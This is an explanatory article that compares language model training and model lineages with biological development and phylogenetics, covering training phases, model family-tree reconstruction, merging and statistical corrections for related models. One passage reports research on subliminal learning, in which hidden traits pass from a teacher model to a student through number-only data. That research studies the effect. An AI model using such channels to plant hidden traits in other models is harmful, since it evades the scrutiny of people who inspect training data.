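The small GPT-2 models in the grammar study resembled a finished recurrent network more than they resembled a much larger GPT-2. This is weak evidence for Haeckel's view, because similarity in that study mostly followed overall accuracy, and Choshen and colleagues concluded that architecture couldn't explain it.

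Changing the order of the training text doesn't seem to change the order of the phases a model goes through. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on differently ordered text went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Evolution can break recapitulation by changing when one part of the body matures relative to another, but the changes in timing in these models did not alter the sequence of phases.

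The psychologist Jean Piaget held a weaker view of recapitulation that suits networks better. He thought an individual's development could parallel the history of its kind because similar external constraints shape both. Researchers who counted words and networks that learn by gradient descent were both constrained by the statistics of written language, and the simpler statistics were easier for both to capture.

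Researchers could test this explanation on artificial text. If every word were equally common but some word pairs were more common than others, a network should have no separate word-frequency phase, because its first guess would already match the word frequencies. The place of n-gram models in history would not change.

### Large and small models at equal loss

The second claim is that a large model early in training behaves like a smaller model with the same loss. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested it on six sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, all trained on the same text. They compared the models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss L:

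perplexity = e^L

For example, a loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Models of different sizes made similar predictions for the same tokens when they had the same perplexity, and their average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks was also similar. The sizes differed clearly when the models were compared by computing power or amount of training text. In *EvoLM* (2025), learning rates made mid-run checkpoints do worse than finished models at equal token counts. Comparing models by perplexity also avoids some of this problem.

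This result is closer to Haeckel's view than to von Baer's. Von Baer's fourth law predicts that an early stage of the large model should resemble only an early stage of the small one, but here it also resembles the small model's finished state.

Xia and colleagues had to look hard for exceptions. They tried adding random words to ordinary text and using wrong answers to test questions, but the larger models gave even these higher probabilities. Then they generated text by subtracting one model's probabilities from another's:

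score(word) = P(word, 125-million model) − P(word, 30-billion model)

The researchers discarded negative scores and rescaled the rest into probabilities. The resulting text was grammatical but odd, as in "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Models tended to get better at predicting this text at first, but the larger ones later got worse while the smallest leveled off. Models of different sizes disagreed on this text even at the same perplexity. Since the researchers designed the text to bring out disagreement, this result shows that differences exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

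Later studies mostly support the rule at moderate and low loss, but support it less well at the start of training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights mostly fell on one curve when plotted against loss. However, during the first 10% of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing of the curves may explain this, since the numbers came from published graphs, but the exception matters because the claim needs to hold early in large runs.

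Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test questions. They fitted this curve:

L(test) ≈ K × (L(general) − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a kind of model can reach on the two sets of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the model's size, changing the optimizer settings, or switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba barely moved it. Two models with the same training data and similar loss should therefore do about equally well on tests. But on some tests the curve fitted poorly at high loss, where most of the checkpoints came from early in training.

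*Nexus* (2026) describes a training method designed to break this rule. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, it changed the loss on general text by only 0.007 compared with ordinary training, but lowered the loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by 0.086. Equal loss seems to be a good guide to equal abilities when models are trained in similar ways, but it doesn't guarantee them.

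The pattern can closely resemble the one Gould kept, in which new steps are added at the end. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four sizes of OLMo 2 as they learned to compare two named things. All four first relied on how common the names were, then on the order in which the names appeared. The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights stayed at the second stage. The 13-billion version moved on to a correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. The 7-billion version trained on almost four trillion tokens, so a lack of text is unlikely to explain why it stayed at the second stage.

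The 32-billion-parameter model did not start from a 7-billion model's weights, so it did not evolve from a smaller model by adding a final stage, as a biologist might suspect of larger animals that showed the same similarity to smaller ones. More likely, the models pick up patterns in a similar order because they all learn from similar text by the same method, and size limits how far they get. Loss is then a rough measure of how far a model has got, which would explain why it predicts behaviour so well.

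The 5-gram model had the same average accuracy as a GPT-2 model but different strengths, so the similarity between neural models isn't just a result of matching them on average performance. Researchers can use this similarity to guess from a small model what a larger one can do at the same loss, but it gives them no reason to treat the small model as an ancestor.

### Do training runs start alike and grow apart?

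Von Baer's third law suggests that training runs should be most alike early on and then diverge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. To compare two models A and B on the next word in a passage, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

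D = Σ P_A(word) × ln[P_A(word) / P_B(word)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the models agree exactly, D is 0. If A gives "sugar" and "milk" 50% each while B gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. They averaged D over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases.

Little changes until about step 16. All the models give every word nearly the same probability, so their predictions are already somewhat similar. Between steps 16 and 256 they become much more alike as they learn how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverge sharply as they begin to use context. After that they slowly converge again, and larger models converge faster. The smallest models hardly converge at all in this last phase, and finish about as far apart as they began.

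The loss falls throughout, so the models get better at predicting text even while they diverge. For example, suppose two models have learned neither of two facts, and then one learns the first while the other learns the second. Both have improved, but their predictions now differ on both facts. Their predictions match again once each has learned the other fact.

The five runs of Chang and colleagues followed a similar course. They were most alike when their predictions matched word frequencies, became less alike until around the 5-gram stage, and then grew more alike again. The dip was shallow, since the correlation between runs stayed above 0.95 at every checkpoint after step 1,000. But correlation can miss differences in confidence, which is one reason Fehlauer and colleagues used divergence. They warn that the learning rate is still rising during the early phases, which may affect the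 pattern. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest models had the same learning rates and still differed in how well their seeds agreed.

Embryologists have also found problems with von Baer's claim about early stages. A frog's whole egg divides into cells, while in a hen's egg only a small disc on top of the yolk does. Frog and chick embryos look most alike later, when both have a notochord, neck grooves and a tail, and then they diverge again. Biologists call this pattern the hourglass, because the range of forms is wide at the start, narrow in the middle and wide at the end. In 2010 Alex Kalinka and colleagues found it in the gene activity of six species of fruit fly. A common explanation is that the parts of the body depend on one another most in the middle of development, so a change then does the most damage.

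| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Baer | Most alike | Growing apart | Least alike |
| Hourglass | Different | Most alike | Growing apart |
| Pythia seeds | Fairly alike, then much more so by step 256 | Sharply apart by step 2,000 | Larger models more alike again; smallest change little |

Von Baer's prediction about the early stages holds up fairly well, since the runs agree closely at step 256, only 0.2% of the way through training. The rise in agreement before that step looks like the upper half of an hourglass, though this point is hard to call the middle of development. The prediction that later stages keep growing apart, which von Baer and the hourglass share, fails in the larger models.

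Runs that differ only in their seed, however, are more like identical twins than like the different species, such as frogs and chickens, that von Baer compared. Comparing models trained on different data is closer to what he did. Choshen and colleagues trained the same small GPT-2 design on encyclopedia articles and books, on web pages, on film subtitles and on news. The choice of text affected which kinds of grammar the models learned first, but this effect shrank as training continued. These models also grew more alike, at least in grammar.

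Models probably differ from embryos because frogs and chickens grow into different adults, while models trained on the same text all approach the same target, the actual probabilities of the next word. Models that matched it perfectly would make identical predictions. Even models trained on different collections of English text have similar targets, because the texts share most of their grammar. If this explanation is right, a model trained on French novels and one trained on computer code should become less alike as they train, much as von Baer described in embryos.

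It also fits the results for individual words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds came to agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, which give a model much less to learn from, they ended up further apart than they started.

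## How family trees of models are reconstructed

Many models literally descend from other models, unlike transformers, which only resemble n-gram models early in training. Someone copies an existing model's weights and trains the copy further. Developers share many of these copies on Hugging Face, a public website, often without saying where they came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models there lacked information about their parentage. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct family trees from the models themselves, partly to help settle disputes about ownership and licences.

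### What passes from one model to another

Two models can behave alike because one began as a copy of the other, because one was trained on the other's outputs (known as distillation), or because their developers used the same text or the same recipe. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, is an example of the first two. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 7B on about 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

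Inheritance requires that something pass from parent to child, so that a different parent would have produced a different child.

| Link | Example | What passes between the models | Inheritance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Llama 7B and Alpaca | Every weight, before further training | Yes |
| Outputs as training data | text-davinci-003 and Alpaca | A sample of the older model's behaviour | Yes, but partial |
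| Shared training text | OPT and Pythia | Nothing | No |
| Reused recipe | The 1B and 12B sizes of Pythia | Nothing | No |

Recipes have their own history, which Kaznatcheev and Kording had in mind when they wrote about algorithms evolving. But a family tree of recipes can't show whether a particular model got its weights or behaviour from another.

### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds trees from outputs alone, so its method also works for models whose weights are secret. The method is borrowed from population genetics. A gene can come in several variants, called alleles, and biologists compare populations by how common each allele is. PhyloLM treats a context (a piece of text for the model to continue) as a gene, the next token as an allele, and the model as a population. A model counts as a population because it can continue the same text differently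 each time.

The researchers took one set of contexts from mathematical web pages and another from computer code, cutting each text off after 20 to 100 characters. They needed contexts that different models might continue differently. "May the force be with" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "you". They ran each model 32 times on each of 128 contexts and kept the first four characters of every continuation. Comparing characters instead of tokens avoids a mismatch when one model produces "Biden" as a single token and another produces it as "Bi" and "den".

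They then calculated a similarity S and a distance D, using formulas from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei:

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

D = −ln S

P₁(a|g) is the share of tries on which the first model continued context g with a, and each sum covers all contexts and continuations. Suppose there is only one context, with two possible continuations. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the denominator is √(0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.595. The similarity is therefore about 0.942 and the distance about 0.060.

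Steady mutation makes the similarity between separated populations decay exponentially, so biologists take the logarithm of the similarity to get a distance that grows in proportion to time. Models don't necessarily change at a steady rate, so the distance in PhyloLM measures how differently two models behave, and we can't read it as the time since they separated.

The last step, neighbor joining, turns the distances into a tree. The obvious approach would be to pair the two closest models, but this fails when some models have changed much more than others. Suppose A and B share one parent, C and D share another, and B and D have changed a lot. The distances might be 5 for A–B and C–D, 3 for A–C, 6 for A–D and B–C, and 9 for B–D. The closest pair is A and C, which is wrong. Neighbor joining instead picks the pair with the lowest score:

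Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

Here n is the number of models, d is the distance between two of them, and R is the sum of one model's distances to all the others. A and B score 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24, while A and C score 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22. The method correctly joins A and B, replaces them with a single branching point, and repeats the calculation.

Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on part of the Mistral family, whose developers had disclosed the parentage of their models. They built trees from the five newest models and checked whether the trees showed how four older ones connected them. The tree based on mathematical contexts did. The tree based on code had the right branches, but its root was in the wrong place. Neighbor joining doesn't determine a root, and without one a tree shows which models are close but not which came first.

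They then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly formed separate groups, and Llama models also grouped by version and size. But the method treats every model as the tip of a branch, as biologists do with living species whose common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is still available, so it appears at the tip of a branch beside its own descendants.

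Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on six standard tests, holding out each family in turn and predicting its scores from the other families. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, so the predictions accounted for roughly half the variation. With mathematical contexts, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, to 0.88 for the exam questions in MMLU. PhyloLM can thus estimate what a new model can do with little computation. The predictions don't confirm the tree, though, because unrelated models that behave alike should also get similar scores.

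### Comparing whole answers

Four characters are a small part of a model's behaviour. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the full answers that 305 models gave to 600 prompts. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers joined each model's 600 lists end to end and compressed the result into 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA.

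To test the method, they took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Their best version ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for PhyloLM. Each test used only about 33 pairs, and random pairs are fairly easy to recognise because the two models usually come from different families. In a harder test, in which all the models split text into tokens the same way, their best version scored 96.0% and PhyloLM 76.0%. The choice of prompts made little difference, and strings of random words worked about as well.

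The classifier also flagged some pairs that Hugging Face doesn't list as related. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these to gaps in the records. That explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which come from the same developer, but less convincing for Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different ones. Those two models may have been trained on similar text, or the classifier may be wrong.

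*LLM DNA* includes a proof that this DNA has a property called inheritance, but the proof shows only that models with similar enough behaviour have similar DNA. Wu and colleagues define an evolution as any change that keeps a model's behaviour within a set distance of the original, so two unrelated models would meet the definition if they behaved alike.

The length of a branch is a poor guide to how much training separates two models. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics problems, its DNA moved by 0.69. With 10,000 problems, it moved by 0.80, so a thousand times as much data added only about a sixth to the distance. Chance may explain part of the 0.69, because a model's output is partly random.

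The resulting tree runs from older designs such as Google's Flan-T5 to recent Llama and Qwen models, although the method had no access to release dates. The chronological pattern is real, but Llama doesn't descend from Flan-T5, so a path through the tree can reflect the history of the field without showing which models descend from which.

PhyloLM and *LLM DNA* both use genetic terms for what a biologist would call traits. Developers copy a model by copying its weights, and the model's answers result from those weights, much as a bird's song results from its genes and what it has learned.

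### Reading descent from the weights

Models trained separately start from different random weights, so their billions of weights have almost no chance of matching. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Horwitz and colleagues used this to recover family trees, mostly of image classifiers, from the models' weights. They measured the straight-line distance between two models' weights in each layer and averaged it over the layers.

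They needed a different measure for models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

W₀ is one table of the original weights, α sets the size of the addition, and B and A are two narrow tables that training adjusts. Their shared width r is the rank of the addition. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts almost 17 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts about 66,000. The difference between parent and child then has a rank of at most 8, and the difference between two such children at most 16. Horwitz and colleagues could therefore use the rank of the difference between two models as the distance between them.

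A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For this, they used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Six zeros, a −2 and a 2 have the same average squared deviation but a kurtosis of 4. The researchers found that kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned child should have lower kurtosis than its parent. A program then searches for the tree that minimizes the total distance plus a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis.

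In four collections of 105 image models, each containing five separate family trees, the method got between 83% and 100% of the links right, including their direction. It did worst on the collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two were siblings. The method requires knowing whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two stages. It also assumes that every model has only one parent.

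Very similar weights are strong evidence of copying. Dissimilar weights are weaker evidence against it, because anyone can renumber a network's hidden units, which makes the weights look unrelated without changing the outputs.

### What developers record

The weights of sibling models tend to be further from each other than from their parent's weights. Horwitz and colleagues confirmed this for three copies of an image model that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. If two copies each move a distance of 1 from the parent in unrelated directions, they end up √2, or about 1.41, apart.

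*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares models by their labels, such as licence, languages and task, instead of their weights. It uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including any parent models that developers had listed. One family, which began with IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Relatives had more similar labels than random pairs did, but siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, the reverse of the pattern found in weights.

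Sibling models have more similar labels than parent and child do, so the labels must tend to change in the same direction. If they changed at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because both siblings would have changed independently. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, and 84% of those changes fitted a single order, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages also shrank towards English, and children's descriptions were about half as long as their parents'.

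Laufer and colleagues treat the labels as the models' DNA, but people and software write the labels for each upload, and fine-tuning doesn't copy them. About 30% of the descriptions of derived models contain phrases such as "automatically generated", so siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same tools. The study is good evidence about what developers do, but it can't show whether their models' abilities changed in the same direction.

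### Similar models without a common ancestor

Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes because both have to move quickly through water, not because a common ancestor had that shape. Biologists call this convergence. To avoid mistaking it for kinship, they can compare stretches of DNA that natural selection doesn't push towards the same result.

A language model's outputs are a poor choice by this standard, because training on similar text pushes models towards the same predictions. Michaelov and colleagues found this even across architectures. PhyloLM, for example, mixed OPT and Pythia models with a version of Falcon. Yax and colleagues point out that all three learned from versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

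Weights are closer to the evidence biologists look for when they infer shared ancestry, which is a trait that probably didn't arise twice independently. Many arrangements of weights work equally well, so two separate training runs are unlikely to end up with the same one.

Models can also be related without behaving alike. On code, PhyloLM placed Falcon-7B further from its fine-tuned version than from Falcon-40B, which has separate weights. It also failed to match Mistral 7B with itself when one copy received plain text and the other the same text through a chat service, which adds hidden formatting. An output-based tree is therefore best for suggesting which models to investigate. Records or weights can then show whether one model came from another.

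### Merged models

Bread wheat combines the genomes of three wild grasses, so no single branch of a family tree can show its ancestry. Biologists use the word reticulation for descent in which branches join as well as split. Developers produce the same pattern when they merge models by averaging their weights, whether the models are branches of one run, as in OLMo 2, or have longer separate histories.

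A method that assumes each model has one parent can give the wrong ancestry when models have been merged. Suppose someone fine-tunes two copies of a base model, and their weights move a distance of 1 in unrelated directions. Averaging the two copies gives a merged model about 0.71 from each, while the base model is 1 from each. The merged model therefore looks like their parent if distance is the only evidence.

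Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives so that they could work with trees. They found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of link, so a tree is a reasonable first approximation for copied weights. A preliminary experiment by Horwitz and colleagues suggests that both parents of a merged model can also be identified from weights. Distillation is harder to track because the records Laufer and colleagues used cover fine-tuning, adapters such as LoRA, merging and compressed copies, but not the use of another model's outputs.

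*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging models to genetic recombination in sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful gene variants that arose in different individuals. But a child inherits each variant whole or not at all, while averaging weights dilutes it. If only one of four parent models has learned a skill, the average keeps a quarter of the corresponding change in weights. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin in 1867, when many people thought that children were blends of their parents. If they were, a rare advantage would be halved in each generation and soon disappear.

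Gilestro's experiments show that merging models can combine their skills, as recombination does, but can also dilute them. Three copies of a small language model each learned a different kind of easy puzzle. Merged models scored 0.65 across all three kinds, while the best specialist scored 0.59. On harder puzzles, with a larger model, the merged model only equalled the best specialist at 0.41. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50. Dilution therefore matters when a skill is hard enough that the base model isn't already close to having it.

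### When lineages can no longer merge

Horses and donkeys can breed, but their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile. Populations that have separated tend to accumulate genetic changes that are harmless in each population but damaging in combination. We might similarly expect that the longer two models are trained separately, the more likely a merge of them is to fail.

In Gilestro's experiments, conflicting labels harmed merged networks more than long separate training did. Pairs of small image classifiers started from the same trained network and then learned different labels for some of the same images. As the share of conflicting classes grew, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Other pairs learned different classes without conflict, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but the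 network made by averaging the two scored 0.955.

Language models behaved similarly. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", one using ascending order and the other descending. Merging them damaged performance on these requests, because one model can't follow both conventions. Specialists that trained for longer on unrelated tasks merged better. Gilestro acknowledges that other researchers have found longer training harmful to merging, so the result may depend on the models or the merging method.

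Gilestro also tried to predict how much accuracy a merge would lose, using 39 pairs of specialized language models. The loss had a correlation of 0.45 with the share of questions on which the two parent models disagreed, but no detectable relationship with the distance between their weight changes. So although weights are more useful for finding out whether two models are related, outputs are more useful for guessing whether they can merge.

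Conflicting conventions don't fully explain why merged lineages lose accuracy. In a longer experiment, three lineages each learned a new skill in every generation. After six generations, those that merged with another lineage every time had an accuracy of 0.27, compared with 0.80 for those that never merged. Changing when the lineages learned conflicting conventions didn't change when accuracy began to collapse. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 0.66. Plants can do something similar when seeds that have lain dormant for years grow and breed with later generations, and saved checkpoints make this easy to do with models.

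### Hidden traits in training data

Distillation passes on only a sample of what the older model can do. Gilestro compares the loss to genetic drift, in which a rare variant disappears from a small population by chance. In the simplest version, a model is a set of items with probabilities p, and diversity is the chance that two random draws differ, H = 1 − Σp². If each generation learns from n samples of the previous one's output, the expected diversity after t generations is:

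H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity disappears in about 138 generations. Adding ten real examples to each generation keeps about 95% of the diversity, regardless of the number of samples. Trained networks don't follow this model exactly, and an image generator needed about twice as much real data.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

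The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If training has moved the teacher slightly away from the shared starting point, a small step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. This can change the student's behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. A student with different starting weights could match the teacher's numbers through different weight changes. How much a student picks up from a teacher's outputs may therefore depend on whether the two models share an ancestor.

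Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After LoRA training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions.

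Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong in general. Cloud and colleagues saw it more consistently in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA was responsible there too because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

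## Comparing models without counting relatives as independent evidence

A pattern found in twenty models may have fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence behind it if many of the models share a developer, a recipe or training text. Biologists have the same problem with species, and their solutions apply to models better than most of their vocabulary does.

### Two hundred species from two ancestors

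Biologists often test ideas by plotting one trait against another, such as brain weight against body weight, across many species. Felsenstein (1985) showed in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that the usual statistics can badly overstate what such a graph proves.

Suppose two species separated long ago, and one now has both a larger body and a larger brain. Two points always lie on a straight line, so this pair can't show that the traits tend to change together. Each species then gives rise to 100 daughter species almost identical to itself. A graph of brain size against body size now has 200 points, and an ordinary test finds a very strong correlation, but all of it comes from the original difference. Choosing 50 of the 200 at random doesn't help, because they still come from the same two clusters.

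Felsenstein also gave a less extreme example, with 40 species in two groups of 20. The two traits had changed independently, yet the ordinary test found a significant relationship. Felsenstein reckoned that the number of independent points on the graph was closer to three than to 40.

The problem disappears if a trait adapts to its surroundings so fast that ancestry leaves no trace in it. Felsenstein doubted that this happens often and thought that anyone who relies on this assumption should say so.

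### Independent contrasts on a four-species tree

Felsenstein's solution is to compare changes that happened on separate branches of the tree. For example, take four imaginary species of lizard:

| Species | Body length (cm) | Tail length (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 |
| B | 14 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 21 |
| D | 22 | 19 |

Species A and B split two million years ago, and so did C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs split nine million years ago. If we treat the species as independent, body length and tail length have a correlation of 0.88.

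The method of independent contrasts works from the tips of the tree towards the root:

1. **Subtract one species from its closest relative.** A minus B is −2 cm for the body and +2 cm for the tail. This difference depends only on what happened after A and B split, so it is independent of the difference between C and D, which is also −2 and +2.
2. **Divide by the expected size of the difference.** A and B have each had two million years to change, four million in total. If variance grows in proportion to time, the standard deviation is √4 = 2 in suitable units, so each pair gives scaled contrasts of −1 and +1.
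3. **Replace each pair with an average.** A and B become a single point with a 13 cm body and a 12 cm tail, and C and D become one with 21 cm and 20 cm. When the two branches differ in length, the species on the shorter branch gets more weight.
4. **Lengthen the branch below each average.** The average is only an estimate of the ancestor, and this adds uncertainty. The added length is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two removed branches. Here it is 1, so the seven-million-year branch counts as eight.
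5. **Repeat.** The difference between the two averages is −8 for both traits. The total branch length is 16 and its square root is 4, so the scaled contrasts are −2 and −2.

Four species therefore give three contrasts. Their correlation, calculated around zero because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary, is:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²) = (−1 − 1 + 4) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Here x and y are the contrasts in body length and tail length. Within each pair, the species with the longer body has the shorter tail, and only the old split between the pairs supports a positive relationship.

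The calculation assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, a random walk in which each small step is equally likely to go up or down. LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* notes that the unscaled differences are independent under any model where lineages evolve separately, but the scaling requires Brownian motion. Felsenstein gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. Selection can push a trait in the same direction for a long time, and a change in climate can push several lineages at once.

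### How much evidence twenty models supply

Two sizes of Pythia don't descend from a common ancestor, so there is no branching tree from which to calculate contrasts. But they share a recipe and training text, so it is reasonable to treat each family as a group of similar models with no finer structure. Grouping models this way is a special case of the biological method. A textbook chapter, *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, analyses the same simulated data first as measurements grouped by location and then as species on a tree whose groups all branch from one point, and gets identical results.

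Suppose we want the average of some trait over 20 models, in four families of five. Let ρ be the correlation in that trait between two models of the same family, n the number of models and m the number in each family. Then:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, this is 20/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 20/4.2, or about 4.8. The average over these 20 models is as uncertain as an average over 4.8 unrelated ones. Adding more models to the existing families hardly helps, since even a hundred per family would give an effective sample of only about 5. Adding a fifth family of five models would raise the effective sample from 4.8 to about 6.

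The formula assumes that the families are the same size, that all models vary equally, and that every pair within a family has the same correlation. It also assumes that models from different families are uncorrelated. This is the hardest assumption to accept, because most language models learn from text collected from the same web. If models from different families had a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would be 20/(1 + 4 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.3), or about 2.3.

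The value of ρ depends on the trait. Models in one family might have similar writing habits but very different arithmetic scores, so a family has no single effective sample size.

Relatedness can also make a comparison more precise. If a trait has variance σ² across models and correlation ρ between relatives, the difference between two relatives has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, that is a fifth of the variance for two unrelated models. Comparing models from the same family is therefore a better way to measure how size affects a trait, just as a nutritionist might prefer to compare diets in twins.

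### Simpler corrections

The most common correction is to give each family its own adjustment in the statistical model:

score = a + b × size + family adjustment + remainder

Here a is a baseline and b is the effect of size. The adjustment accounts for anything that raises or lowers all of a family's scores together. It works best with many families, because four give a poor estimate of how much families vary. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* warns that such quantities can be harder to estimate than slopes, and advises against trusting the P-values from established methods.

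Holding out whole families tests whether a pattern extends to new ones. A researcher fits the pattern on three families and tries to predict the fourth, as PhyloLM's developers did with test scores. Holding out models at random is a much easier test, because a close relative of each test model stays in the training set. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) describes this problem in AI models of proteins. One such model, ProGen3, did better when its training data kept more near-duplicate sequences. Its loss fell by 0.076 on test proteins 30% similar to the training data, and by 0.329 on those 90% similar.

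The crudest correction, which requires the fewest assumptions, is to compare pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and count how often the two traits differ in the same direction. Felsenstein credits the idea to a student. With models, we could take one small and one large member of each family and count how often the larger one scores higher. If size made no difference, the larger model would score higher in all of four families one time in 16, or about 6%. The test therefore needs at least five families to reach the usual 5% standard, however many models each contains, and with five the probability is about 3%.

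### What changed when linguists corrected for ancestry

Linguists face the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, when they look for rules that hold across the world's languages. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) discusses the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The correlation looks strong worldwide, but within each large region it is weak and sometimes negative. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in Oceania and the Americas, so the worldwide pattern is mostly a difference between regions.

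Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, corrected for ancestry in 1,626 languages from 175 lineages. One comparison looked at two features of word order. English puts the verb before its object ("eat fish") and uses prepositions ("in water"), while Japanese does the reverse in both cases. Jäger and Wahle first counted languages, then weighted each lineage equally, and finally estimated how often languages switch between the patterns and what mixture this would produce in the long run.

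| | Count of languages | Lineages weighted equally | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features as in English | 54% | 28% | 23% |
| Both features as in Japanese | 42% | 66% | 61% |

The English pattern is more common in the raw count largely because several big language families have it. After correction, the Japanese pattern is much more common. The two features remain clearly correlated, although the estimate falls from the roughly 0.92 implied by the raw counts to 0.64. Simply weighting the lineages equally gave frequencies close to the full model's, which is encouraging for anyone who has to correct for model families without a detailed history.

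Michael Dunn and colleagues had concluded that word-order rules differ between language families. Jäger and Wahle tested this by fitting one model in which all lineages change in the same way and another in which each has its own rates. They compared the models' predictions using whole lineages as the units, and the shared model did better for all 28 pairs of features. The two studies asked slightly different questions, however. Dunn and colleagues looked for the same correlations in each family, which are hard to establish in a family with little variation.

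### Do models learn skills in the same order?

Liu and colleagues, who tested whether compound skills appear after their components, also compared the order in which different models learned skills. They used 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 compound, and models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from four families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360. A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of answers right. Models learned copying early, followed by tasks such as capitalizing letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. They learned several kinds of reasoning and multistep arithmetic late or never.

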